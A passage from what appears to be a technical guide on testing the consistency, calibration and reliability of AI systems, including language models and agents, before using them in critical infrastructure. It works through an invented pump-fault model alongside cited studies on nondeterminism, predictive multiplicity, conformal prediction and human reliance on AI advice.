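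| Do small, harmless changes alter the output? | Change inputs in ways that shouldn't matter | Flip rate: answers that change ÷ all cases | Sensor noise or a choice of words can decide the result |
| Does behaviour survive time and updates? | Rerun a fixed set of cases at intervals and after every change | Regression rate: cases right before and wrong now ÷ cases right before | Earlier test results no longer hold for some cases |

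Testers need to know the right answers to calculate the regression rate and to check that retrained models are about equally accurate. The other three tests take less work because they can be run without knowing the right answers, but this also makes their results easy to mistake for evidence that the system is right.

### Repeated runs

Testers who run the same cases five times can compare ten pairs of runs, and the average disagreement across those pairs is the measure in the table. They should also count the cases that changed at least once. That count can only rise with more runs, so it means little without the number of runs. Five runs can also miss rare changes. A case whose answer changes in one run out of 20 would give the same answer in all five runs 77% of the time.

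A fixed pump model running by itself on one computer should give the same answer to the same recording every time. If it doesn't, something uncontrolled in the software is changing the answer, and the supplier should find it before anyone measures anything else. Consistent answers are harder to get from language models.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which leads many people to expect the same answer whenever they ask the same question.

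A language model often gives different answers to the same input, even when it is set to always pick the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds the numbers that make up each token's score, which shifts the scores very slightly. When two tokens nearly tie, a slight shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ because the model chooses each token based on the text before it. The answer a control room receives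 can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server.

The lab sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

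LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for a widely used serving program. Fifty trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. An operator can therefore get repeatable answers if it or its supplier controls the server. Operators often fix the seed of the random number generator instead, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the deliberate randomness, not the rounding differences.

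Tests run under the wrong conditions can completely miss inconsistent predictions. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's choices when it handled texts singly and in batches of 32. Its preferred token changed at only 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. But one change can alter the rest of an answer, and in a test on school maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere. The effect also depended on the length of the input. With 512 tokens, the scores never shifted, whatever the batch size, so a supplier who tested only at that length would report perfect consistency. With 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, the scores shifted at about 54% of steps.

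A model's conclusions can change as well as its wording, which can make its accuracy vary. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, so much of the larger figure is due to the small number of problems in the first test. The variation almost disappeared when the computers used more digits in their calculations. The researchers recommend either using more digits or running the test several times and reporting the spread.

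A model's performance can also depend on which company hosts it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently with different hosts, which may compress the model or format requests in their own ways. An operator that tests a model with one host and buys it from another has tested a different system from the one it will use.

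### Average success and repeated success

An agent takes many steps to finish a task, so a small difference early on can lead it to a different result. Three measures describe how often it succeeds. If p is its chance of completing a particular task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, then:

- average success, written pass@1, is p
- the chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
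- the chance of success in all k attempts, written pass^k, is p^k

Testers calculate each measure separately for each task and then average the results across tasks. The order matters, as in the example of two hypothetical agents that both succeed in 90% of attempts overall.

| | Agent with a 90% chance on every task | Agent that always completes 90% of tasks and never completes the rest |
|---|---|---|
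| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Success in all five attempts | 59% | 90% |

Nobody can distinguish these agents by their average performance or by running each task once. An operator who found out which tasks to withhold from the steadier agent could use it safely. That approach wouldn't work for the other agent, because it might fail at any task.

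The right measure depends on whether a second attempt is possible. If an agent drafts a switching plan and an engineer checks it, the engineer can ask for another draft, and pass@k describes how useful the extra drafts will be. If an agent opens valves itself, it can't take back a wrong move, so an operator should judge the agent by pass^k.

To estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, testers consider every possible group of k runs and calculate the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded. With four successes in five runs, both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 64%, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

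They also show how repeated runs can make a test look bigger than it is. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is:

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ N) ÷ M

Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation within tasks. In a simulated test of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. This is the same mistake as counting three recordings of one pump fault as three faults.

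The share of tasks an agent completes every time can be much lower than its average success rate. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on a Claude Sonnet model succeeded in 19.3% of single runs but completed only 12 of the 87 tasks (13.8%) in all five runs. It completed 24 tasks at least once, so it was unreliable on half of the tasks it could complete. The tasks were evidently hard, so the percentages are weak evidence about routine work.

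Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They scored each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if four out of five succeed and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of tackling a task. The study covers web research and airline customer service, with a single set-up for each, so an operator would have to repeat it on its own work. The researchers suggest setting minimum consistency scores that an agent acting alone must reach before it leaves a trial.

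The same score is also 1 for a task on which the agent fails every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers more recent models, found a type of decision on which 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at any task right, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Rerunning such an agent and comparing its answers would falsely reassure the operator. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never completes. An operator can act directly on that list, which is hard to do with a single score.

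### One model in eight configurations

People who set up a language model have to choose how to word the instructions, whether to include examples and what form the answer should take. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much these choices matter. The task was to sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Trained people had already labelled every question, and Yorke counted an answer as accurate if it matched their label.

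All eight configurations used GPT-4o, and an organisation could defend choosing any of them. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing between them and six examples, and asked only for a label. The others left out the examples or the rule, asked for reasoning before the answer, mentioned the historical period or the speaker's party, or let the model reply in free text.

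The configurations' accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. But their labels differed on 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions with complete results. On 215 of those 291, some configurations matched the human label and others didn't.

Some of this would have happened without any change of configuration. Yorke ran the default configuration five more times, and pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, with 5.42% of questions changing label at least once. Each alternative disagreed with the default on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels, well above the 2.78% average between repeats. The comparison is imperfect because the repeats came five months later and the supplier may have changed the model in between. The 24.3% also depends on how many configurations Yorke compared, since adding a ninth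 could raise it but not lower it.

The configurations agreed with each other more often than with the human coders. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, which differed from the human one. The human label may be wrong in some of these cases, since a question can cover several topics. The human coders filed one MP's question about a women's refuge in financial trouble under law and crime, while three of the configurations filed it under social welfare. But agreement among the eight configurations cannot show which label is right, because they are versions of one model with the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

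Yorke also shows how a supplier could raise its accuracy figure without improving anything. If the supplier reports only on the 908 questions where all the configurations agree, the default's accuracy rises from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label has changed. By subtraction, the default was right on only about 40% of the questions left out. Somebody still has to deal with those questions, which are not a random selection. They include half of the questions about public lands, for example. Dropping disputed cases can be sensible if they go to a person, but the supplier should then report both accuracy figures and the number of cases dropped.

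A rule for sending doubtful cases to people was just as sensitive. Yorke's hypothetical rule, which flagged any answer with a score below 0.99, flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. The lowest figure came from a version that reasoned before answering. Its score may have come from before the final answer, so the result is more a warning about this way of extracting scores than about reasoning. Even so, if an operator planned its staffing around one configuration, another could send its reviewers forty times as many cases, or almost none.

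The broad conclusions varied less than the labels did. The same five topics were the most common in every configuration, but the top two swapped places in three of them. Similarly, a water company that used a language model to sort maintenance reports by type of fault could probably trust it to identify the five most common faults, but not to decide which of two similarly common faults should get next year's money.

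This exploratory study covered only one task, sorting questions by topic, which is not safety-critical. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may agree more. Yorke originally ran 17 configurations but lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and could analyse only the eight whose labels and scores survived. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to other systems. The method can be, and it needs little more than a few reruns and a case-by-case comparison.

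### What official guidance says about consistency

Yorke also examined 37 documents, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions, to see whether they call for checks like these. Both sets call for testing and human oversight. The UK documents mostly tell public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU ones put more of the testing on suppliers. Both leave the choice of measures and thresholds largely to whoever does the testing.

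Some of the guidance mentions stability. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and a UK testing framework recommends looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts. The AI Act requires consistent performance but sets no measure of agreement between runs. Yorke found no passage specifically about how dropping disputed cases inflates accuracy. A supplier could probably follow much of this guidance and still report one accuracy figure from one run.

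The survey shows what the documents call for, which may differ from what organisations do. It also leaves out national guidance from EU member states. AI tools helped sort the passages. Yorke checked every entry, but no second person coded the passages independently. One document comes from the energy regulator Ofgem, but most concern public administration, so sector rules for infrastructure may be more specific.

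### Equally accurate models that miss different faults

Suppose the pump supplier retrains its model on a slightly different selection of past recordings, and the old and new models each miss 12 of the 600 test faults, including three that both miss.

| | New model catches the fault | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches the fault | 579 | 9 |
| Old model misses it | 9 | 3 |

The models disagree on 18 of the 600 faults, or 3%. That is high for two models that each miss only 2% of faults, since they could disagree on 4% at most. Of the 21 faults that at least one model misses, they disagree on 18, or 86%. For most of these hard-to-detect faults, the result depends on which training run the supplier happened to sell. A consistency report should therefore give the disagreement rate for difficult cases as well as the overall rate.

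Predictive multiplicity means that several models with similar accuracy disagree on individual cases. The operator can use this disagreement to miss fewer faults. If it ran both models and treated an alarm from either as an alarm, it would miss three of the 600 faults, or 0.5%, and the upper bound on the miss rate would fall from 3.2% to about 1.3%. It would miss about one fault a year instead of four, though the crews might get up to twice as many false alarms.

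Both models missed the same three faults. If their errors were unrelated, the expected number of shared misses would be about 0.24 (12 × 12 ÷ 600), so three suggests that something makes these faults hard for both models, and perhaps for the temperature cut-out too. The company should find out how the cut-out responded to those three faults before relying on a second model to reduce serious outages.

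### Measuring conflict between models

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for systems that answer yes or no. Both start from the Rashomon set, a group of models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best model's.

conflict ratio of a case = the smaller of (models answering yes, models answering no) ÷ all models in the set

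δ-ambiguity = cases with a conflict ratio above δ ÷ all cases

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If three of ten retrained pump models missed a fault, its conflict ratio would be 0.3, so it would count towards the δ-ambiguity at δ = 0.25 but not at δ = 0.4. In the example with two models, 18 faults have a conflict ratio of 0.5. The other 582 have a ratio of 0, including the three that both models miss.

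Listing every good model is usually impossible, so the researchers train a sample. They find the best model they can, train many more with different settings and different random selections of the data, and keep those within the margin. Varying the data is essential. In an artificial dataset where half of the cases were impossible to predict, 10,000 models trained on the same data showed far too little conflict. When each model was trained on a fresh random selection, 200 models were enough to come close to the truth, except at the highest levels of conflict.

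The same pattern appeared in 253 models trained to predict from US census data whether a person had a job, and in most tests on other datasets and types of model. For simple decision trees, a sample could also be checked against the complete set of models. On data about reoffending, 500 sampled trees disagreed on 48% of cases, while the full set of over two million disagreed on 52%. A supplier could therefore get a useful estimate from a sample without a huge computing bill, although the complete comparison covered only one simple type of model.

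The choice of margin deserves more scrutiny than it gets in the study. In both main experiments, ε was 0.1, which allows models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. In the employment test, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so one that was right 67.6% of the time also qualified. Some of the measured conflict may therefore come from less accurate models. With other types of model, the researchers used a margin of two points and varying the data still helped, so their advice on method is better supported than the exact amounts of conflict they measured. For the pumps, a margin of ten points would allow a model that missed 12% of faults, more than the crews miss now. The company should ask for a margin of a point or less.

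Models that nobody will use still matter, because the one the company buys will be replaced. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research showing that small numerical differences during training can change the results about as much as a different random seed can. Even a supplier that retrained on the same data with the same settings could therefore deliver a model that misses different faults. The operator can use high conflict ratios to identify the cases where predictions are likely to change.

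### Whether the AI Act requires results for individuals

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific individuals as well as overall. They cite its requirements that the technical file include the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons" and that the instructions for use include, "when appropriate", the system's performance regarding specific persons. They conclude that conflict ratios are one suitable way to meet these requirements, and that suppliers should give operators a tool to calculate the ratios.

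Their reading goes further than the Act's text. Both passages refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but the article omits "or groups of persons" when it quotes them. A supplier could therefore reasonably report accuracy by age group, for example, without giving a figure for any individual. The words "when appropriate" further weaken the duty towards operators. The argument is stronger for the technical file, because that requirement has no such qualification, but the file goes to the authorities. The researchers are more cautious in places, writing that the information "might" or "can" cover individuals, and they accept that the Act doesn't specify which individuals to assess.

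Even if the Act did require individual results, a conflict ratio would show only whether models agree about a case, not how well they perform, because they can all be wrong. The three shared pump misses have a perfect ratio of 0, and so would a topic that all of Yorke's configurations got wrong. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a ratio of 0 may only mean that the sample of models was too narrow, but shared error is a separate problem that a wider sample might not fix.

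The passages also concern people on whom a system is used, such as job applicants. The water company's model is used on pumps, so the passages would be of little use to the company even if the model were high-risk. The practical recommendation is still good. Whatever the Act requires, an operator can ask for conflict ratios in its contract and send someone to check when good models disagree.

### Small changes to the input

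To test how a model responds to small changes, engineers first decide which changes should not affect its output. For the pump model, they might add electrical noise within the sensor's stated accuracy, start each recording a second later, or replace the sensor with another of the same type. For a language model, they might reword a question or change the format of a date.

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before the change, and cap the result at 1. The agents they tested stayed accurate when tools failed or data fields were renamed, but some were noticeably less accurate when a question was only reworded. This is a problem for a control room, where staff on different shifts will describe the same alarm in different words.

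That ratio can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose that, with noise added, the pump model catches six of the 12 faults it used to miss and misses six it used to catch. It still misses 12 of 600, so the ratio is 1. The flip rate is 12 ÷ 600, or 2%, so noise changes the result for as many faults as the model misses. Testers should report both figures and check which way the answers changed.

A low flip rate is good only if the model still responds to changes that matter. Engineers should pair each harmless change with one that matters, such as the change in a trace when a bearing begins to fail, and confirm that the model then gives a different answer.

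### Time and updates

To check whether a system behaves consistently after an update, testers run a fixed set of cases with known answers on the old and new versions. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 booking tasks, average success rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, but the new version did worse on 24. Some of those 24 declines are probably noise, because only 35 of the improvements and declines combined were statistically significant. Still, someone who relied on a task that really did get worse would not have benefited from the higher average.

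When each case has one result before an update and one after, testers can use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases whose results changed. Suppose an update to the pump model catches eight of the 12 missed faults but misses five that the old version caught. It now misses nine of 600, which the supplier might call a 25% improvement. But if both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance about 58% of the time, so the test gives no real evidence of improvement. The regression rate is 5 ÷ 588, or 0.9%, and the engineers can examine those five faults one by one.

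Behaviour can also change when the operator hasn't changed the model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that different processors or software versions may produce different numbers. Many suppliers also offer a model under a general name and replace the underlying version, which is why Yorke couldn't separate the effects of time and configuration. The operator should insist on a dated version and rerun the fixed cases at regular intervals to detect unannounced changes. Those cases won't reveal drift in the pumps, because the recordings never change. The plan for reviewing the decision should cover when to retest and what to do about the result.

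### Consistent and wrong

Consistency cannot make up for a high miss rate, so the two have to be read together. A pump model that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on every measure in this section. Its answers would be the same on every run, in every configuration and after every update. Its regression rate on faults could not get worse, because there would be no previously detected faults for an updated version to miss.

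Consistency is not the same as safety either, because safety also depends on which faults the cut-out catches. If the cut-out works equally well for both models, one that misses a different 2% of faults each time does no more harm than one that always misses the same 2%. But a model that always misses the same kind of fault concentrates the harm. If that kind is common in one make of pump, all the stations with that make could lose their protection at the same time.

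Inconsistency can help when a system gets several chances to catch a fault. Suppose a fault lasts for ten hourly checks, and the model has a 50% chance of catching it at each one. If the checks were independent, the model would miss the fault at all ten only about once in 1,000 times. A perfectly consistent model that missed it at the first check would miss it at every later one too. Successive recordings from one pump are very similar, so real checks would be far from independent, and the company shouldn't count on this benefit. Still, a supplier could make a model more consistent and less safe at the same time.

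### When variation is harmless

Variation is harmless when every version of the answer leads to the same acceptable action. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and a maintenance report can tell a crew to replace a bearing "within a week" or "within seven days". Testers should therefore compare answers by what people would do with them, because counting differences in wording would make a usable system look erratic. Variation is also harmless when the answers give two equally safe ways to relieve an overloaded power line and an engineer chooses between them.

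Yorke suggests that people can tolerate more variation when they are exploring a subject than when they are allocating money or judging a service. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against making language models deterministic at all. This argument has some merit, because variation can be a useful warning. If a model is almost evenly split between two answers, repeated runs may show it, while a deterministic server would return the same answer every time and hide the split.

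That is a reason to look for variation during testing. In service, an operator may still need repeatable answers so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Staff may also stop trusting an alarm that appears and disappears while the pump's condition stays the same. The company could test with varied runs and then operate in deterministic mode.

Variation matters when one of the possible answers is dangerous. A model that recommends a safe switching sequence 99 times in 100 and an unsafe one the other time scores well on both average performance and consistency. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the unsafe sequence could cause and what would stop it from being carried out.

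### What a consistency report should contain

Yorke proposes a short record that covers the intended use, the version tested, the cases left out, the changes in individual answers, the errors that all configurations share, and anything nobody tested. Yorke hasn't tried it out in practice, but it would fit on a page. For the invented pump model, it might look like this:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
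| Use, and why variation matters | Warning crews of developing faults; a missed fault can lead to an overflow |
| What the supplier tested | One dated version with a fixed alarm threshold, on the type of computer the company will use |
| Cases | 600 separate faults, none left out |
| Repeated runs | Five runs; no answer changed |
| Configurations | Three lengths of recording; answers differed on 9 faults |
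| Retrained models | One alternative with the same miss rate; they disagreed on 18 of the 21 faults that either missed, and both missed 3 |
| Small changes | With sensor noise, 12 answers changed and the number missed stayed at 12 |
| Latest update | Caught 8 faults missed before; missed 5 caught before |
| Not tested | Healthy pumps, floods, changes of sensor |

The entry for healthy pumps is a serious gap, because false alarms could vary between versions even if misses didn't. A single consistency score would hide this gap. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate for similar reasons. It also recommends reporting which failures recur, how severe they are and how long the system takes to return to a safe state.

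The same document advises setting minimum results before the runs begin. No general threshold exists, and a flip rate of 2% might be trivial for sorting reports but alarming for a controller that opens valves. The water company could base its minimum on harm, for example by rejecting any update that misses a fault the old version caught and the cut-out would not catch, however much the average improves.

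The company could repeat runs and add noise to recordings itself if the supplier gives it access to the model. Only the supplier can retrain the model, so the company has to ask for the retraining test before it signs the contract.

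## Telling operators when to rely on a single prediction

When an alarm comes in from a pumping station at night, the operator on shift has to decide whether to wake a crew. They need to know how likely this alarm is to be real, and whether the model's training data contained anything like the recording that set it off. Even a consistent model with a known miss rate doesn't give them this information. The 2% miss rate describes faults that raise no alarm.

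### How many alarms are real

If the invented pump model raises a false alarm on 0.1% of its 350,400 hourly checks a year, crews get about 350 false alarms and 196 true ones, counting one alarm for each fault it catches. Checks of healthy pumps vastly outnumber faults, so only about 36% of alarms are real even though the model is right on 99.9% of those healthy checks.

| False alarms per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real, if the miss rate stays at 2% |
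|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 350 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 or 4 | 98% |

In practice, raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases the miss rate, so the supplier should report both rates at several thresholds.

On cost alone, crews should answer every alarm even when only 36% are real, because a 36% chance of preventing a £50,000 loss is worth £18,000, far more than a visit costs. But crews may stop answering if most alarms are false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human-factors research in which false alarms often led people to neglect automation. If the water company's staff ignored one alarm in ten, without knowing which were false, they would lose about 20 real faults a year on top of the four the model misses, which is worse than the 20 that inspectors miss now.

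### Calibration

Staff could set priorities better if each alarm came with a probability that it was real. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 90% of the alarms marked "90%" turn out to be real faults. To check this, engineers group past alarms by their stated probability and count the real ones. For the invented company's 546 alarms in a year, the result might be:

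| Stated probability of a fault | Alarms | Real faults | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 50% | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| 10% | 276 | 28 | 10% |

This model is overconfident in its highest predictions. Someone who believed the 90% figure would expect 15 false alarms in that group but get 30. A calibrated model would produce at least that many less than once in 1,000 years. Engineers can often fix this simply by making the software display 80% instead of 90%, then checking the new figures on later alarms.

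The alarms in the bottom row, marked 10%, are nearly always false, but they include 28 real faults, so a company that switched them off would miss more faults than its inspectors do. It could instead leave those alarms until morning.

Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. A model that marked every alarm "36%" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help staff decide which to answer first. Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration for some pumps. The 120 real faults in the top row could come from 100 alarms on newer pumps, of which 95 were real, and 50 on an old make, of which only 25 were real. Alarms on the old make would then be right 50% of the time, not the stated 90%.

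### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right answer. Suppose the pump software also estimates which of four types of fault a pump has, so that the crew can bring the right parts. The company wants the list to include the true type 90% of the time, a figure called the coverage.

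1. Engineers set aside 99 past faults whose type they know and which the supplier did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true type. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. The position is 90% of 100, which is the 99 cases plus the new one. If the result isn't a whole number, they round it up.
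4. For a new fault, the software works out the score that each type would have if it were the true one, and lists every type whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For example, if the 90th score is 0.85, the software lists every fault type to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 70% to a bearing fault, 20% to a seal fault, 7% to a blockage and 3% to an electrical fault, the crew would take parts for the bearing and the seal.

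The list is guaranteed to include the true type with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged (*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research*, 2026). *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the proof. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the list includes the true type.

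The proof holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists, and a list of all four types is useless even though it always includes the right one. The company should therefore ask for the average length of the lists as well as their coverage. The number of calibration cases also limits the coverage that can be guaranteed with useful lists. Guaranteeing 99.9% takes at least 999 cases, which is about five years of the company's faults.

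The 90% is an average over both future faults and possible sets of calibration cases, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that an unusual batch of data could in principle make the lists wrong for nearly all future cases. That is extreme, but with 99 calibration cases, a company's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 85% would not be very surprising.

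The average over future faults matters more. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that coverage can be better than promised for easy cases and much worse for hard ones. If the old make of pump accounts for a quarter of the faults, the lists could be right 96% of the time for newer pumps and 72% for the old ones, and the guarantee would still hold. Engineers can correct this for a known group by calibrating that group separately, though the old make, at 50 faults a year, would take two years to supply 99 cases. No method can guarantee the promised coverage for every possible recording without further assumptions.

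The guarantee no longer holds once the data drift. After the pumps have aged or the company has fitted new sensors, a new fault is no longer exchangeable with the 99 old ones, and its score may tend to fall near the top of the ranking. The software's lists will still look the same as before.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can also assign a high probability to a diagnosis it has no basis for. For example, the probabilities of the four fault types add up to 100% even if the pump has a fifth type.

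Fixed rules catch the obvious cases, such as a make of pump missing from the training data or a current that the motor cannot draw. For the rest, engineers can measure how much a new recording differs from the most similar ones in the training data, then rank that difference against those of 99 ordinary recordings set aside for comparison, as they would a conformal score. If the new recording's difference is the largest, the software flags it as unfamiliar. An ordinary recording would have only a 1% chance of being flagged.

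At 350,400 checks a year, that 1% is about 3,500 ordinary recordings, or nearly ten a day. The company would want a much stricter threshold, which requires more comparison recordings. It has plenty, since nearly all its recordings are of healthy pumps.

Engineers will find it harder to measure how many unfamiliar recordings the check would catch, because they can only test the kinds they think of. They could train a copy of the model without any data from one make of pump, then see how many of that make's recordings the check flags. Even a check that caught every unfamiliar recording could still miss wrong answers. For example, a slowly cracking shaft can produce an ordinary-looking recording that the model rates as healthy.

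### Declining to answer

A system that can identify doubtful cases can decline to answer them and pass them to a person. Its error rate on the remaining cases falls, but somebody has to do the extra work. Suppose the water company sends its most doubtful checks to reviewers, who spend five minutes on each:

| Share of checks passed to people | Reviews a year | Reviewers' hours a year | Faults the model still misses by itself |
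|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 350 | 29 | 3 |
| 1% | 3,504 | 292 | 2 |
| 5% | 17,520 | 1,460 | 1 |

If the reviewers catch every fault sent to them, the first 29 hours of review save one fault a year. At £50 an hour, that costs £1,450 and avoids a £50,000 loss. The last step takes 1,168 more hours to save one more fault, which costs £58,400, more than the fault itself would have cost. The figures also assume that the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, because reviewers never see a fault that the model misses with confidence. The company should ask for this table for the exact version it will run, since the share of answers that one referral rule flagged in Yorke's experiment depended heavily on the configuration.

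An annual total doesn't show how much work reviewers face in the busiest hours. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were given between 6 and 15 cases to classify in each two-minute round. The results from the 18 who completed enough of the work fitted a simple model in which each case takes 12 seconds, so a person can properly check at most ten per round. The pump reviewers would reach their limit in a storm. If the pump model gave no assessment for all 40 stations at once, one reviewer would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to check them, and another 40 recordings would arrive every hour.

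A referral rule should therefore depend on how busy the reviewers are, and the company needs a safe default for cases nobody has time to check, such as treating them as alarms. Warning staff early also helps. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed assistant for power-grid control rooms that warns staff in advance when it has low confidence in its actions, so that they have time to take over.

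### What AI advice does to people's decisions

The best evidence from a control room comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms. The second also had a system that prioritised them, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. Each group dealt with three equipment failures.

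The AI helped people respond faster in the two simpler scenarios. In the third, when a flood of alarms came in and advice would have been most valuable, it made almost no difference. It didn't significantly reduce the share of people who failed to control the situation in any scenario. Prioritising the alarms, which needs no AI, reduced failures during the flood, although this was one of about 30 comparisons and could be due to chance. A company whose staff struggle with too many alarms might do well to try prioritising them before trying AI.

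*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator and probably many of the same participants, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. With the AI, the average time people took to switch to manual control fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the first scenario and from 267 to 63 in the second. However, participants using the AI did worse on questions about the state of the plant that researchers asked during the task. A questionnaire afterwards showed no such difference, so the organisation running a plant can't rely on staff to report that they are losing track.

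All three scenarios simulated plant failures, so the experiment shows little about bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a much larger study that did test bad advice, in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses each rated their concern about ten patients, with and without AI predictions. They did well if they were more worried about patients heading for an emergency than about the others. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by over 100%. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers say that the nurses didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that this wasn't for lack of effort.

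Experience only partly protects operators from being misled by a wrong prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. A real product that was wrong this often might lose radiologists' trust sooner, so the exact figures may not carry over to practice.

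The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which they were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction meant extra work. A pump company that makes staff fill in a form to overrule the model, but not to agree with it, encourages them to agree. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found more reliance on automation when people were short of time and others found less.

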